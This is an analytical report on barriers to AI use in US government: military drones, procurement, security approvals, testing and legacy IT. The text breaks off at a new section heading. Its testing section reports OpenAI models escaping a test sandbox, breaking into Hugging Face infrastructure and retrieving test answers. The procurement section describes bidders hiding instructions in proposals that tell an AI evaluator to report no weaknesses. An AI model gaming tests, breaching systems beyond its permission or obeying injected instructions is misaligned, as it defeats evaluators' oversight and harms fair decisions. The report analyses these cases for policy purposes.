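*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) examines autonomous drones, which navigate and make decisions without human control. Adopting them involves far more physical obstacles than adopting AI in a claims office. Jake Steckler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on his service as a US Army aviation officer and on interviews with defense officials, Ukrainian soldiers, people in the defense industry and academics. He sorted the barriers into eight overlapping categories and judged how hard each would be to overcome. His judgments are qualitative, so they cannot be used as values for T and C.

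The eight categories are technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and oversight. AI could help most with the technical and bureaucratic ones, by helping engineers improve object-recognition software or by preparing procurement files. It could do little about political obstacles. The Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk drone for over a decade, and congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Cultural inertia is hard to place among the four kinds of bottleneck, but it resembles a political one because people with power in their own units have to agree to changes. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, a US warship captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

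Steckler's most telling example is the Army's physical fitness test, which involves no advanced technology. The Army began developing a new test in 2013, spent four years on research, started a trial in 2017, made the test official in 2022 and, after Congress became involved, replaced it with another version in June 2025. If AI had done the initial research instantly, the process would still have taken eight years, making it only 1.5 times faster. Some of those eight years went into analysis, so the true limit on the speedup is somewhat higher. But the Army also needed to see how soldiers coped with the test, and the new equipment strained units' logistics.

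Even a very large speedup of one step may change little overall. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of US strikes in Iran, but that this had not brought strategic success or changed how the United States fights.

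For drones, manufacturing is a harder limit than analysis. The Pentagon's Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Steckler blames bureaucracy and, in part, a depleted industrial base. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world. AI can make such shortages worse. A maker of unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes for engines with builders of AI data centers, who buy the same engines for their generators.

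People also take time to train. Operators of the Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling before they fly real missions, and Ukrainian soldiers say pilots of small attack drones need about three months to become minimally effective. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently, although the F-16 is an old and proven design.

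Testing involves all four kinds of bottleneck. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the contract award but was not cleared for operations until 2019, six years later. AI could analyze test data and run simulations, but US law also requires field tests under realistic combat conditions. Ukraine cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, mainly by tolerating failure in cheap equipment. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. A benefits agency cannot treat a wrongly denied claim that way, because the claimant may have lost her home by the time anyone notices. Steckler wants the military to keep and expand its tests, partly through digital test environments. As a warning, he cites the M-16 rifle, which often failed in Vietnam after the military rushed it there.

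Steckler thinks a major war would remove many of the barriers. Political barriers would fall early and bureaucracy would speed up, since budgets would pass quickly and officials would accept more risk. He expects the worst industrial shortages to last, because a country cannot make a component it has no factory for, however urgent the need. This supports separating reform from AI in the 40-month example, because delays caused by disagreement can disappear when incentives change, while overcoming a physical bottleneck takes years of earlier investment.

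Military AI that consists only of software avoids much of this. Hardware can also be fielded quickly when the design is simple and already exists. SpektreWorks, a small manufacturer, copied an Iranian attack drone and had its version flying in combat less than a year after winning a $30 million contract. Software still needs computing power, and weak electricity grids and local opposition have stalled some American data centers. A benefits agency can rent computing from a cloud provider, leaving it with smaller tasks such as scanning paper files and training its examiners.

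## AI agents in public procurement and defense acquisition

The disability agency must buy claims agents before it can use them. In a federal purchase, the agency states what it needs, finds out what companies sell, publishes a solicitation inviting bids, and evaluates them. A contracting officer then awards the contract. A losing bidder may protest, and the agency has to manage the contract until it ends. Nearly all of this is reading and writing, so procurement looks like one of the easier parts of absorption for AI to speed up.

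### How long a purchase takes

The best US figures on how long contract awards take come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO tracks procurement administrative lead time, which it defines as the time from soliciting offers to awarding the contract. Its most recent figures cover Pentagon contracts from fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Over that period, the median fell from 36 days to 29 for contracts worth between $250,000 and $50 million, but rose from 185 days to 255 for larger ones. High-value competitive purchases take longer still, averaging 322 days against 31 for all competitive purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service, which cites the same study.

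These figures leave out the beginning of the process. The Interior Department's Interior Business Center measures lead time only from when a contracting officer accepts a complete package, with approved funding, a cost estimate, specifications and market research. An office that spent five months on those documents and one month on the award would report a lead time of one month. Language models are good at drafting such documents, so AI could save an agency months without changing its reported lead time.

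A bid protest adds time at the end of a procurement because the agency usually has to hold off on the contract until the Government Accountability Office (GAO) rules. GAO has 100 days to do so, and it met that limit in every case in fiscal year 2025 (GAO 2025).

### Stating the need and finding sellers

*Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), a study of small-business contracting, found that agencies could use AI for market research, data analysis, drafting required reports and detecting fraud. It also warned of inaccurate output, weak data security and bias. Panelists told GAO that human review could reduce some of these risks. The study described what AI might do and did not measure any time saved.

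The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has been rewriting its purchasing rules and already uses AI in a modest way to help staff understand them. In April, GSA (2026) told its contracting staff to upload the new text to its chatbot, GSAi, and ask it their questions before emailing the policy office. GSA also decided not to publish marked-up versions of each change, and suggested that staff and contractors use AI tools to compare the old and new rules. This saves the policy staff some work, but contracting officers have to find out for themselves whether the chatbot has misread a rule.

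CORAS, a software company, sells an agent platform called Gary that turns plain-language requests into finished reports and paperwork. *GSA, CORAS Ink OneGov Deal to Widen Federal AI Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports the company's claim that agencies can build small applications on the platform within days, compared with the six to twelve months that custom software typically takes. The company's president says that a person approves every result. The claim covers the time needed to build software but not the time an agency needs to buy anything.

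Buying AI is harder than buying most things. Officials told auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that they struggled to find technical experts to evaluate proposals and to understand what AI would cost. The agencies also did not regularly collect and share lessons from earlier purchases. An AI adviser could supply some of the missing expertise, but an agency with no experts would have trouble judging its advice. The adviser also could not learn from problems in past contracts if nobody had recorded them.

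### When AI reads the bids

Evaluating bids takes a lot of reading, and an error can lose a company a contract. The Pentagon has said it used AI to help evaluate bids in several recent solicitations. A US Special Operations Command solicitation disclosed that AI might summarize proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make every final judgment, and the tool would not save its reports. The law firm Burr & Forman discusses this solicitation in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*

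The firm's lawyers object that when an agency weighs quality against price, its list of strengths and weaknesses is essentially the whole basis for the award. They also ask how a losing bidder could challenge a report that no longer exists. The second objection is stronger because the problem is easy to fix. People make mistakes in evaluations too, but they leave notes, and saving the AI's output would take the agency almost no time.

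Trax International alleges in a lawsuit that AI errors affected the Army's award of a contract worth roughly $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Trax lost the contract to Southwest Range Services, and GAO denied its protest in May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reports that GAO's decision concerned an alleged conflict of interest. Trax sued in late July. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), the company alleges that the Army used an AI tool that invented references to its proposal, and that none of the evaluators checked them. It also says the Army has conceded that one weakness it listed has no support in the documents. Trax argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result because the winning bid was $29.4 million higher. The Army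 declined to comment, and the claims remain allegations.

A contractor called Salient CRGT accused a Pentagon agency of letting AI evaluate bids in place of its staff, and GAO dismissed the allegation in January. Lawyers at Burr & Forman think the company dropped the argument because it lacked the information to prove it. David Timm, a partner at the firm, told reporters that few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as "high-impact", which would trigger the minimum safeguards. A bidder may therefore have to prove that AI misled the evaluators without knowing whether they used it.

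Existing law gives bidders a possible basis for protesting awards made with AI, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the official who picks the winner to make and document an independent judgment. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably succeed because an agency failed to document its decision. An agency that saves a month by letting AI read the bids could lose more than that if it has to evaluate them again.

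### Bidders have the same tools

Companies can use AI to write bids as easily as agencies can use it to read them. If a small firm can prepare a proposal in two days instead of three weeks, it will bid on more contracts. That is good for competition, but if the number of bids doubles, evaluators who read twice as fast with AI save no time. Polished writing also becomes a weaker sign of a competent company, so agencies may have to rely more on past performance and live demonstrations, which take longer to assess than documents.

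Bidders can also try to manipulate an AI evaluator. They can hide instructions in a proposal, for example in white text telling the model to report no weaknesses. Some scientists did this in 2025 with manuscripts that they expected AI to review. An agency can strip out hidden text fairly easily, but it is harder to stop a bidder from running the published evaluation criteria through a commercial model and rewriting the proposal until the model finds no weaknesses. No rule forbids this, and the result may be a better proposal or only one that the model rates more highly. Where the agency deletes the AI evaluator's output, as in the Special Operations Command solicitation, investigators would have little evidence of manipulation.

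AI has already changed bid protests. PilieroMazza's *Beware the Hallmarks of AI* describes a decision in which GAO dismissed a protest on other grounds, then spent its last three pages on legal citations that AI appeared to have invented. GAO warned that similar filings could bring sanctions. Sanctions may discourage careless filings, but competent AI-written protests are a bigger problem for an agency's schedule, because they cost the losing bidder very little, may have merit, and can hold up a contract for 100 days.

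### What reform did without AI

The US government changed its buying rules substantially in 2025 and 2026, and most of the changes had nothing to do with AI. An executive order of April 2025 required the Federal Acquisition Regulation to be fully reviewed and simplified. GSA's *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 19* (2025) lists removing language that no statute requires among the aims. Agencies can apply the new text immediately through class deviations, which let them depart from the published regulation before formal rulemaking ends. In January 2026, GSA (2026) approved moving its own non-regulatory requirements into a handbook, which is easier to amend than a regulation, although contracting staff still have to read it. GAO's lead-time figures stop in 2022, so they can't be used to judge whether the rewrite has made purchases faster.

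Another order, in March 2025, directed agencies to buy common goods and services, including information technology, through GSA. Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) found that agencies slowed new awards that fiscal year and spent more on existing contracts.

GSA's OneGov program follows the same approach. GSA negotiates one set of terms with a software company, and every agency can order on those terms. *Mike Lynch* (Edwards 2026) reported in July that the program had saved an estimated $1.2 billion. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles 2026) reported that the figure had passed $1.6 billion by mid-August.

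Savings of this kind depend on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many would not have bought the product at full price. In another attempt to save money, the Department of Homeland Security and the cost-cutting group DOGE canceled technology contracts in 2025, but GAO auditors found that this had not worked as intended, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money*. The claim that OneGov saves time is easier to believe, because an agency that orders from an existing agreement can skip most of the competition process.

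The AI deals were also temporary, and those with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to expire at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's new agreement runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*) and replaces a flat fee with charges for use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). A flat fee suited chatbots because an agency knew its bill in advance. Agents can use far more computing than a person typing questions, which makes the disability agency's budget forecast harder still.

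### GSA's AI contract clause

Early in 2026, after the government's public break with Anthropic, GSA also released a draft standard clause for AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to include it in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. The clause covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). For the disability agency, such terms would govern what a supplier may do with claimants' medical records, so some such clause is clearly necessary.

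A revised version of the GSA clause went out for comment in June and drew more than 75 responses (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The main dispute was about responsibility. Many companies sell platforms that run models made by others, and Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for a model it does not control. Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those publishers may have no relationship with the government and may never see its data, so they could not comply, and agencies would lose access to their models. Both objections are sound, but together they could leave nobody answerable when a model fails. The agency would have to test the model itself, and GAO found that agencies lack the experts to do that.

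GSA issued the final text of its AI acquisitions clause around the start of October and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported relief that GSA had removed from most of the clause the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which comes from an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They must still provide documents on the principles if asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still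 use the vaguer wording to pressure a vendor, though he considered the final version much less harmful than the drafts.

The clause took about eight months from first draft to mandatory use. An AI system could have summarized 75 comments in minutes, but most of the delay came from the comment periods and from disagreement among companies, civil liberties groups and officials, and these improved the final text.

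### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go furthest in handing procurement to AI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, minister for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree accompanying the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella has no legal power of its own to award a contract.

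More than a year later, Diella had mostly made announcements. It presented a new model of centralized purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama described the plan in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government release from about November 2026. Companies would no longer collect certificates from different offices, because Diella would draw their details from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise how specifications are written, spending limits are calculated and bids are evaluated. People would still make the decisions, and Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system.

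The reported start dates also differ. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported in October 2026 that the economy minister expected the use of AI in procurement to begin that autumn. An undated government release, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn 2027.

The agency that built Diella is itself under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which relays the investigative network OCCRP. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation does not prove guilt, but this one shows why a fair algorithm would not be enough, since whoever builds the system, writes the specifications or controls the registers can still favor a bidder.

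Rama's figures suggest that ordinary reform achieved a good deal. He said that purchases negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, before the new AI system existed. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, against 32.3% in the European Union. However, he gave these figures in a speech promoting his reforms, and bidders can rig a tender that looks competitive on paper.

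### How much of the time is paperwork

No source divides the time that US purchases take into paperwork and everything else, but the figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the disability agency's contract is worth more than $50 million. Budgeting starts about 18 months before the money arrives. The median award of that size takes 8.4 months, and a protest could add 3.3. With a protest, the total is nearly 30 months, of which budgeting takes about 60%, the award 28% and the protest 11%.

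Part of the 8.4-month award period is spent waiting for bidders to write their offers. If AI halved the award period, the agency would save 4.2 months, or 14% of the total time. Ordering through an agreement that GSA had already negotiated might save most of the 8.4 months without AI. Drafting the requirements faster would help only offices that had not finished them when their budgets arrived, though there may be many such offices.

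Contract awards account for a smaller share of the time it takes to deliver a weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs, including 75 major defense acquisition programs. Of those 75, the 43 that had delivered a first usable version took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from the start of the program. Another 17 are scheduled to take 149 months, and GAO thinks many of their dates are optimistic. One 255-day award is about 6% of 132 months. Three in a row would be 19%, so even if AI cut the time for all three to zero, the average program would still take about nine years.

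Much of the remaining time goes into developing and testing technology that was not ready. Of 40 programs on a faster track meant to finish within five years, 18 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. The budget adds to the problem because the Pentagon has to secure long-term money before its leaders fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of another GAO report. This gives it reason to sign large development contracts early.

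AI could do some of the cognitive work in defense acquisition. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies in the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle, and several turned out to be immature. An AI agent with the design documents might have produced a first list in days. But the Army was slow partly because nothing forced it to be quick. GAO found that Pentagon policy does not clearly require fast-track programs to start with mature technology. Most programs also told GAO that they were short of acquisition staff, and most were not replacing those who left. Agents could do some of the work of the missing staff, and might help engineers find design faults before a prototype fails a test. They could do little to speed up shipyards and production lines, and GAO's 11-year figure covers only the time until the first units can use a weapon, when much of the production is still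 to come.

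## Security approval and testing of AI systems

After the disability agency signs a contract for claims agents, an official has to decide whether the software is safe to connect to the agency's network, and someone has to test whether it decides claims correctly. The official's approval, called an authority to operate, covers only security. A claims agent could have that approval and still deny every applicant with a rare disease, or judge every claim correctly but leave medical records open to anyone who guesses a password.

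### What an authority to operate checks

Security reviewers check things like who can log in, how the system stores its data and how quickly its maker fixes flaws. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that the process can take 12 to 18 months for one system at the Pentagon. It cites a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported an approval in under six months.

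The law firm PilieroMazza cites a January 2025 report in which the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, attributes some of that time to manual reviews and extensive documentation. Some of it also goes into repetition, because the military services often still redo the whole review even though Congress has told them to accept one another's approvals.

Much of the remaining time can be spent waiting in line. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the whole government, started fiscal year 2025 with nearly 90 services in its backlog and planned to finish 50 that year (FedRAMP 2025). At that pace, the last service in line would have waited almost 22 months. Final authorizations were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. A company also needed a federal agency to sponsor it, and could expect the entire process to take two to three years.

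The wait for security approval matters most for software that changes as often as AI does. If capability doubles every four months, a 12-month review alone leaves an agency eightfold behind the best available AI, and an 18-month review leaves it about 23-fold behind.

Updating an approved product was slow too. In 2023 a software trade group told FedRAMP that approval of a significant change took four to 12 months, so an agency that sought approval for every release might never catch up. FedRAMP has begun to let providers make such changes by notifying their customers instead of waiting for permission. That removes a delay, but the model inside a claims agent can then change before anyone has checked how the new one decides claims.

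### Testing whether the system works

To test capability, the agency could give the claims agent 3,000 closed claims whose correct outcomes its examiners had already settled, and count the serious errors. If it found none, it could conclude by a standard rule of thumb, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of serious errors was below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. This holds only if the sample resembles the claims the agent will handle in service. If the agency did find errors, it would need to know what they had in common, such as handwritten records or applicants with two illnesses, so that it could send similar claims to people.

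Even a long record of testing can miss important failures. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot was a mature, largely automatic system with one narrow job. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding. A language model does many jobs and changes every few months, so testers have far more to cover and must start again with each version.

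### Removing the delay by order

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut much of the wait. He wrote in his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy lists authorities to operate, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. He told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute.

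To get from 12 months to 30 days, the department has to fit everything that AI cannot speed up into those 30 days. Waivers can help, because many review steps come from the department's own rules, but the board cannot waive the legal requirement for realistic field tests.

President Trump broadened the policy in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to speed up their purchasing and submit standard methods for testing AI. He also called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the one-month deadline to this memorandum as well, but its public text doesn't include it.

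The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, gives some idea of the actual pace. When it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model already on the portal, so this is not a fair test of the 30-day rule. Anthropic's Claude never arrived because the company and the Pentagon disagreed about limits on its use, which faster security reviews would not have settled.

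### Five shortages that a waiver cannot fix

Hegseth had ordered seven "pace-setting projects" to show results to their future users within six months. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the department had missed this July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. They somewhat overstate the silence, because in late June the Pentagon had announced one of the seven, a system of AI agents that turns intelligence into options for commanders (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Announcing a system is much easier than showing that it works for its users, though.

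Kane and Chaudhry approve of clearing away old rules but think the Pentagon lacks the capacity to use its new freedom. They identify five shortfalls:

- **Workforce:** The department has too few machine learning engineers, and a new one may wait most of a year for a security clearance. It also lacks contracting staff who can write contracts priced by use, and operators trained to notice when a model invents something.
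- **Compute:** Pentagon-owned computing facilities take six to 18 months to accredit, and classified or complex ones more than two years.
- **Data:** No common system gives AI models access to operational data. Contracts often leave the department without the right to train AI on data from its own operations.
- **Evaluation:** The department relies on benchmarks that vendors supply.
- **Authority to operate:** Approvals still take far longer than the interval between models.

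A waiver could shorten the approvals and perhaps the accreditation of facilities, but it cannot supply engineers or buy back data rights. AI agents could help catalog data and draft better contracts. Once cleared for engineering work, they could also fill in for some of the missing engineers.

The department has also reduced its ability to test. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began work on clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office rule. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

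Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he has reason to stress what is missing. But his and Kane's case rests mostly on staff cuts and missed deadlines that others can check. Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that in September the Pentagon issued software rules requiring its components to verify an AI system's performance before deployment and to keep monitoring it. The rules do not solve the shortage of people to do this work.

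### What automation has saved so far

The best evidence of a faster approval process comes from FedRAMP. By September 2025 it had cleared its old backlog and reduced its final review to under 30 days. GSA, which runs the program, credited a new automated process called FedRAMP 20x for a similar drop, from over a year to about five weeks (GSA 2025). But 20x cannot explain the drop, because only four services had come through its pilot by then, compared with 114 authorizations that fiscal year. FedRAMP's own explanation is simpler. The program moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate every risk and instead checked that agencies had the information to judge risks for themselves.

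20x replaces much of the written paperwork with automated checks, whose results companies report as "Key Security Indicators". For example, a program can confirm every hour that all accounts require a second login step, whereas a reviewer used to read the company's written assurance that they did. The checks are mostly ordinary software and do not need AI.

In the second pilot, the first approvals came on March 6, 2026, 108 days after the start, according to FedRAMP (2026). Conditions were favorable because the pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first one, to prioritized AI services and to certain critical tools. The checks fitted into the companies' existing systems, but the independent assessors were unsure how deeply to test. Presage Technologies completed the FedRAMP process in 62 days after partnering with Knox Systems, according to Jamison's *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP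 Authorization for Vital Sign Tech* (2026), but a single success that a company chose to publicize is weak evidence of the usual wait.

FedRAMP expected to open 20x, its faster process, to the public by the end of March 2026 but finished the rules only in June (Bennet, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, 2026). The first certification outside the pilots came more than 17 months after the program was announced. The AI company Perplexity then became the first to win full certification at roughly the old "moderate" level, the most common one, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). By early November nearly 100 products had begun the process. In 2025 FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, and it had nearly ten unfilled full-time jobs.

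Continuous checks also require more of suppliers. FedRAMP's director wants companies to fix exploitable flaws within days and thinks those that cannot should not sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies say they lack the resources.

The Pentagon has relied more explicitly on AI, but with fewer demonstrated results. Under its Software Fast Track, which began in June 2025, an outside assessor rates a company on 12 risk factors, including cybersecurity and financial health, and the company lists every component of its software, according to DevX. AI was to take over much of the compliance review. The Pentagon planned a final framework for July 2025, MeriTalk reported, but it has published no approval times. The survey that found no approvals under six months came about a year after the launch.

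The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live in October 2026, lets companies submit code for automated security tests before they bid on a contract. The acting head of Army IT wants companies to get an answer within minutes (Mitchell, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, 2026). The Army plans to use leading AI models to combine the security reports and rank the flaws that need fixing. It has not yet reported how long the checks take. Even if they take longer than the Army hopes, testing before the bid should save time because the security work no longer has to wait for the contract.

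### Pilots before standards

GSA has also sped up adoption by piloting new technology before standards are set. Agencies used to wait for standards bodies and White House guidance before deploying a new technology, which took two to three years, according to GSA's chief information officer, David Shive. GSA now builds a basic version, runs a pilot and gives the results to the standards bodies, as Smith reports in *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* (2026). It also has a sandbox for testing AI tools, USAi, and plans to use the resulting data when it negotiates prices.

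Standards written after a pilot can draw on evidence from real use. But thousands of employees may come to depend on the pilot, and standards bodies may then write rules to fit it. Piloting first works best where mistakes do little harm, as with a drafting tool that an agency can withdraw in a day.

The disability agency could pilot its claims agent without harming claimants. Examiners would decide every claim as before, the agent would decide the same claims without its decisions taking effect, and the agency would compare the results. The trial would not save examiners time, but it would give the agency a set of human decisions for testing later models.

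### Whether AI can test AI

Once the agency has those decisions, AI could make testing much cheaper. If an examiner needs two hours per claim, 3,000 claims take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, but the agency would pay for that work only once. Each time the maker released a new model, software could run it through the same claims in a day or so, and examiners would read only the cases where its decision differed from theirs. Other AI systems could create thousands of difficult cases, such as forged doctors' letters or files with hidden instructions. Without such help, the agency could hardly afford to retest every new model.

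An AI grader cannot replace the examiners' answers, however. If a claims agent is right 60% of the time and the AI that grades it makes all the same mistakes, the two will agree on every claim and the agent will get a perfect score. Using another company's model as the grader should help, but models trained on similar text may still share errors.

The agency also has to keep the test answers away from the model. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and retrieved the solutions to their test.

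In 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps evaluated Maven, the AI system that the Pentagon's forces later used to find targets in the Iran war. Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, and could even have overtaken the analysts, but Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public figure in August 2026.

They want Congress to pay universities and federally funded research centers to repeat the comparison on classified data for each new version. They would also give fast-changing models provisional security approval by default, as long as each model still had to pass a separate accuracy test before any targeting team could use it.

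## Government IT failures and what AI coding changes

The disability agency may have to rebuild its old payment and records software before an AI agent can settle claims, and governments have a poor record with such projects.

Before judging a new project, it helps to check the base rate, which is the share of similar projects that went badly. Planners often skip this step because their own plan looks sound, but the people who ran the failed projects usually thought the same. The agency should ask what makes its project different only after checking the base rate. In 2026, the most obvious difference is AI that writes code, which engineers have used to rewrite very large programs in days or months. How much it helps depends on why the earlier projects failed.

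### How often large IT projects go wrong

In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in the Harvard Business Review on 1,471 IT projects, most of them at public agencies. The projects cost 27% more than planned on average, but a sixth of them went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues analyzed 5,392 projects that were completed between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. They found that overruns follow a power law, meaning most are small but very large ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict.

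Suppose, as a made-up example, that one project in five runs more than 50% over budget. If the chance halves each time the overrun doubles, one project in ten runs more than 100% over, one in 20 more than 200%, and one in 40 more than 400%. Under a bell curve with an average overrun of 25% and the same one-in-five chance of passing 50%, only about one project in 170 would run more than 100% over, and practically none more than 400%. A manager who assumed the bell curve would set aside far too little money for the worst cases.

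Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause problems in many others. Their computer simulation produced the same pattern, but that does not prove that real overruns arise this way. They measure failure by cost against budget, so a project that stayed on budget but produced an unusable system would count as a success. A sample of completed projects also leaves out the canceled ones.

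The most quoted figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm that sorts projects into three groups in its CHAOS reports. According to Java Code Geeks' *The CHAOS Report and #NoEstimates*, a successful project is on time and on budget with all its planned features, a challenged one works but is late, over budget and short of features, and a failed one is cancelled. In the 2020 report, 31% of projects were successful, 50% were challenged and 19% failed. The Standish Group (2015) has also used a newer definition of success that requires satisfied users instead of the planned features, so its success rates are hard to compare over time.

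Researchers have heavily criticized these figures. Eveleens and Verhoef argue in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* that Standish measures how well people estimate, and counts errors in only one direction. A company that doubled all its estimates would nearly always succeed by this standard, however wasteful its projects were. Jørgensen, a software researcher, compared the 1994 report's average cost overrun of 189% with similar surveys and judged it probably much too high. The first criticism applies less to the cancellation figure, because counting canceled projects doesn't depend on estimates. But Standish has not explained how it chooses its projects.

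National auditors seldom give a failure rate, but they examine individual systems more closely. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) treats a project as a problem if it is late, over budget or contributes little to the agency's mission. GAO attributes these problems to weak planning, poorly defined requirements and poor oversight. Agencies had not carried out 463 of the 1,881 recommendations it had made on these matters since 2010. Six years after GAO identified the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernization, agencies had finished modernizing only three, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*. Of the 11 systems on a newer list, in GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), only three had complete modernization plans. GAO chose these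 systems because they were critical and old, so they do not represent federal IT as a whole, but the disability agency's payment system would fit the list well.

Britain's National Audit Office, which assesses whether projects are worth their cost, concluded in 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent so far on electronic care records for the National Health Service was not value for money. Later that year, the government announced that it would dismantle the program.

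For a large rebuild, the agency might reasonably start by assuming a better-than-even chance of finishing late or over budget, about a one-in-six chance of a severe overrun, and perhaps a one-in-five chance of cancellation. These estimates may be too optimistic for the biggest systems, because the average project in the 2022 sample cost about $10 million, while GAO's *Agencies Are Monitoring Selected Acquisitions for Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (2025) covers 16 federal programs that will cost at least $50 billion in total, or about $3 billion each.

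### Three failures and their causes

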